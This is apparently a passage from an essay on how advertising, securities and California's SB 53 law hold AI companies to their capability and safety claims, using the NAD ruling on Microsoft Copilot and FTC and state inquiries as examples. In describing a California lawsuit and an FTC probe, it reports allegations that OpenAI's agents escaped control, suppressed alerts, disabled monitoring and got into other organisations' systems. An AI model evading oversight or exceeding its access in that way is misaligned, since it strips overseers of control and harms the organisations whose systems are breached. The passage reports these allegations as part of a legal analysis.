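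In the Microsoft case, NAD worried that people who know Copilot is supposed to make them productive may report that it does. The concern is reasonable, because experienced programmers in a 2025 trial by METR believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had been 19% slower. The rise from 67% to 75% is also weak evidence that Copilot helps more over time, since people who found it useless may have stopped using it. Microsoft had written that users "say" they are more productive, which is what the survey measured, but NAD decided that the precise percentages and time periods made the claim sound objective.

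Microsoft also had to explain its use of "seamlessly". Business Chat, a chatbot sold under the Copilot name, could write the text of a presentation but could not create the slides, so users had to copy the text into PowerPoint. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose such limits. During the review, Microsoft told NAD that it had already removed five other claims, including one that users wrote first drafts 43% faster, so NAD did not judge the evidence for them.

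Internal data helped Microsoft answer another objection, that it had not disclosed Copilot's length limits next to its claims. Copilot could summarise documents of up to about 80,000 words and rewrite up to about 3,000. Microsoft's usage records showed that very few requests exceeded these limits, and NAD accepted that the limits made little practical difference. Engineers who keep good records can therefore help defend accurate claims, as well as stop false ones.

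Microsoft argued that its main customers were technical buyers who could ask questions during a sales process of about nine months. NAD replied that businesses are entitled to accurate advertising too, and that a later conversation can't correct a misleading claim that attracted them. AI developers sell mostly to similar customers, so they would have trouble defending a misleading score by saying that experts know how to read benchmarks.

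### How the evidence rule helps researchers

A company's lawyers can't responsibly approve an objective claim without knowing the evidence for it, and the researchers usually have that evidence. At Larkspur, a lawyer who asks for the LeaseBench results before the launch would see the five runs, the ten attempts per lease and the lower score of the version customers get. The lawyer can then tell the marketer that Larkspur may not be able to defend "82%", so the researcher no longer has to persuade the marketer that the figure is unfair.

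A written objection has more influence than a spoken one. If Larkspur publishes the claim anyway and the FTC investigates, the researcher's email could show that the company knew about the problem. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that an ad is deceptive, but few companies want a regulator to read such an email. The researcher may also have some legal protection against retaliation for reporting a claim they reasonably believe to be illegal.

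Researchers outside the company have influence too, because the legal test depends partly on what experts in the field consider reasonable. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), this standard is still developing for AI, and companies will probably need information about how they trained and tested a model. In a dispute, either side could hire evaluation researchers as expert witnesses, who could cite technical standards as evidence of good practice. If most of the field agrees that a score needs a margin of error, a company that omits it will find it harder to argue that its evidence is adequate.

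Researchers lose this leverage if the company never asks a lawyer about a claim, or makes it in a hurry on social media. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems may well have been such a case.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

Advertising law mostly concerns claims that help to sell a product, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers claims about danger. It prohibits a developer of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developer manages that risk. The rule applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation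 from these larger companies.

The ban covers statements that exaggerate a catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so honest mistakes are usually exempt. But if the developer's own testers had warned in writing that the model refused half the questions, the developer would struggle to argue that a low rating was reasonable.

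No court seems to have applied this ban by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, but the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.

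### When candour becomes evidence

The California lawsuit also shows why a company might prefer to publish less. Attorney General Rob Bonta supported the allegations partly with OpenAI's own disclosures, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, OpenAI had reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and that every major AI lab faces it.

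Bonta had good reason to use these reports, since a company's admissions are often the best evidence. But a lawyer reviewing the next paper on monitoring failures will probably remember how the state used the last ones. A manager who fears a lawsuit may also tell researchers to raise doubts by phone, or to copy a lawyer into every email in the hope of keeping it confidential. Attorney-client privilege can protect a request for legal advice but not the underlying test results, so the surest way for a company to avoid an embarrassing result is not to run the test.

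A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* made the related criticism that if any statement about catastrophic risk could turn out to be misleading, the safest course for a company is to avoid the subject. The exemption for good faith reduces this danger, and a large developer can't avoid the subject entirely, because SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement with each new frontier model. It can still cut back on interviews, blog posts and research papers that no law requires.

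Nobody appears to have measured how often fear of litigation silences researchers at AI companies. That fear should discourage voluntary research more than it discourages testing to substantiate advertising claims, because a company needs test results to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim but has no such need to study problems it could leave out of its advertising.

### False AI claims to investors

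Companies also make claims about their AI to investors, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over false ones. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle two of the first cases. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting investments. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders.

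In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC brought a more serious case, charging Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made them by hand.

These cases were mostly about whether the AI existed or did the job at all, which is easier to prove than a disputed point about a harness. In June 2025, shareholders brought a case closer to capability claims when they sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon the improved Siri would be ready. As in advertising law, a claim based on vague optimism usually fails. Investors must also show that a false statement was material, meaning it would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

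Securities law will become more important as AI developers go public. Anthropic presented its stock offering to investors on 26 October 2026. In a registered offering, buyers can generally sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. A researcher who thinks a sentence about the company's models is too strong would have good reason to say so before the company files the document.

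### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On the same day, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency had started its inquiry that summer and confirmed it in late September. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each about 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. People at other AI companies have also received demands for testimony, but the FTC has not named them. By 4 November the agency had not announced formal action against either company or dates for testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

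The inquiry is mainly about the incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems, but there is also a dispute about what the models did on their own. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting independently. California's lawyers similarly complained that OpenAI's statements about the breach evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. By blaming a rogue model, a company may exaggerate the model's autonomy and draw attention away from its own decisions. Researchers who can read the logs would be well placed to settle how much the models did without instructions.

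The FTC's inquiry also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*), which both companies had used to investigate their incidents. Its inclusion is not an accusation of wrongdoing. But METR is a nonprofit with far less money for lawyers than the companies it reviews, and other evaluators may become more cautious about what they write down if a review can lead to a federal inquiry.

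According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. They alleged that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users.

No public US case so far seems to have centered on a frontier model's benchmark score. Workado comes closest because the dispute was about a percentage from a test, but the model was a student project and the product cost $49 a month. A regulator would find it harder to show that the choice of harness in a launch table misled customers, or that it changed what they bought. Competitors have a stronger motive to complain. Anthropic could challenge OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% and 30.2% before NAD, or sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham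 Act. OpenAI's lawyers would then probably examine the comparisons in Anthropic's own launch posts.
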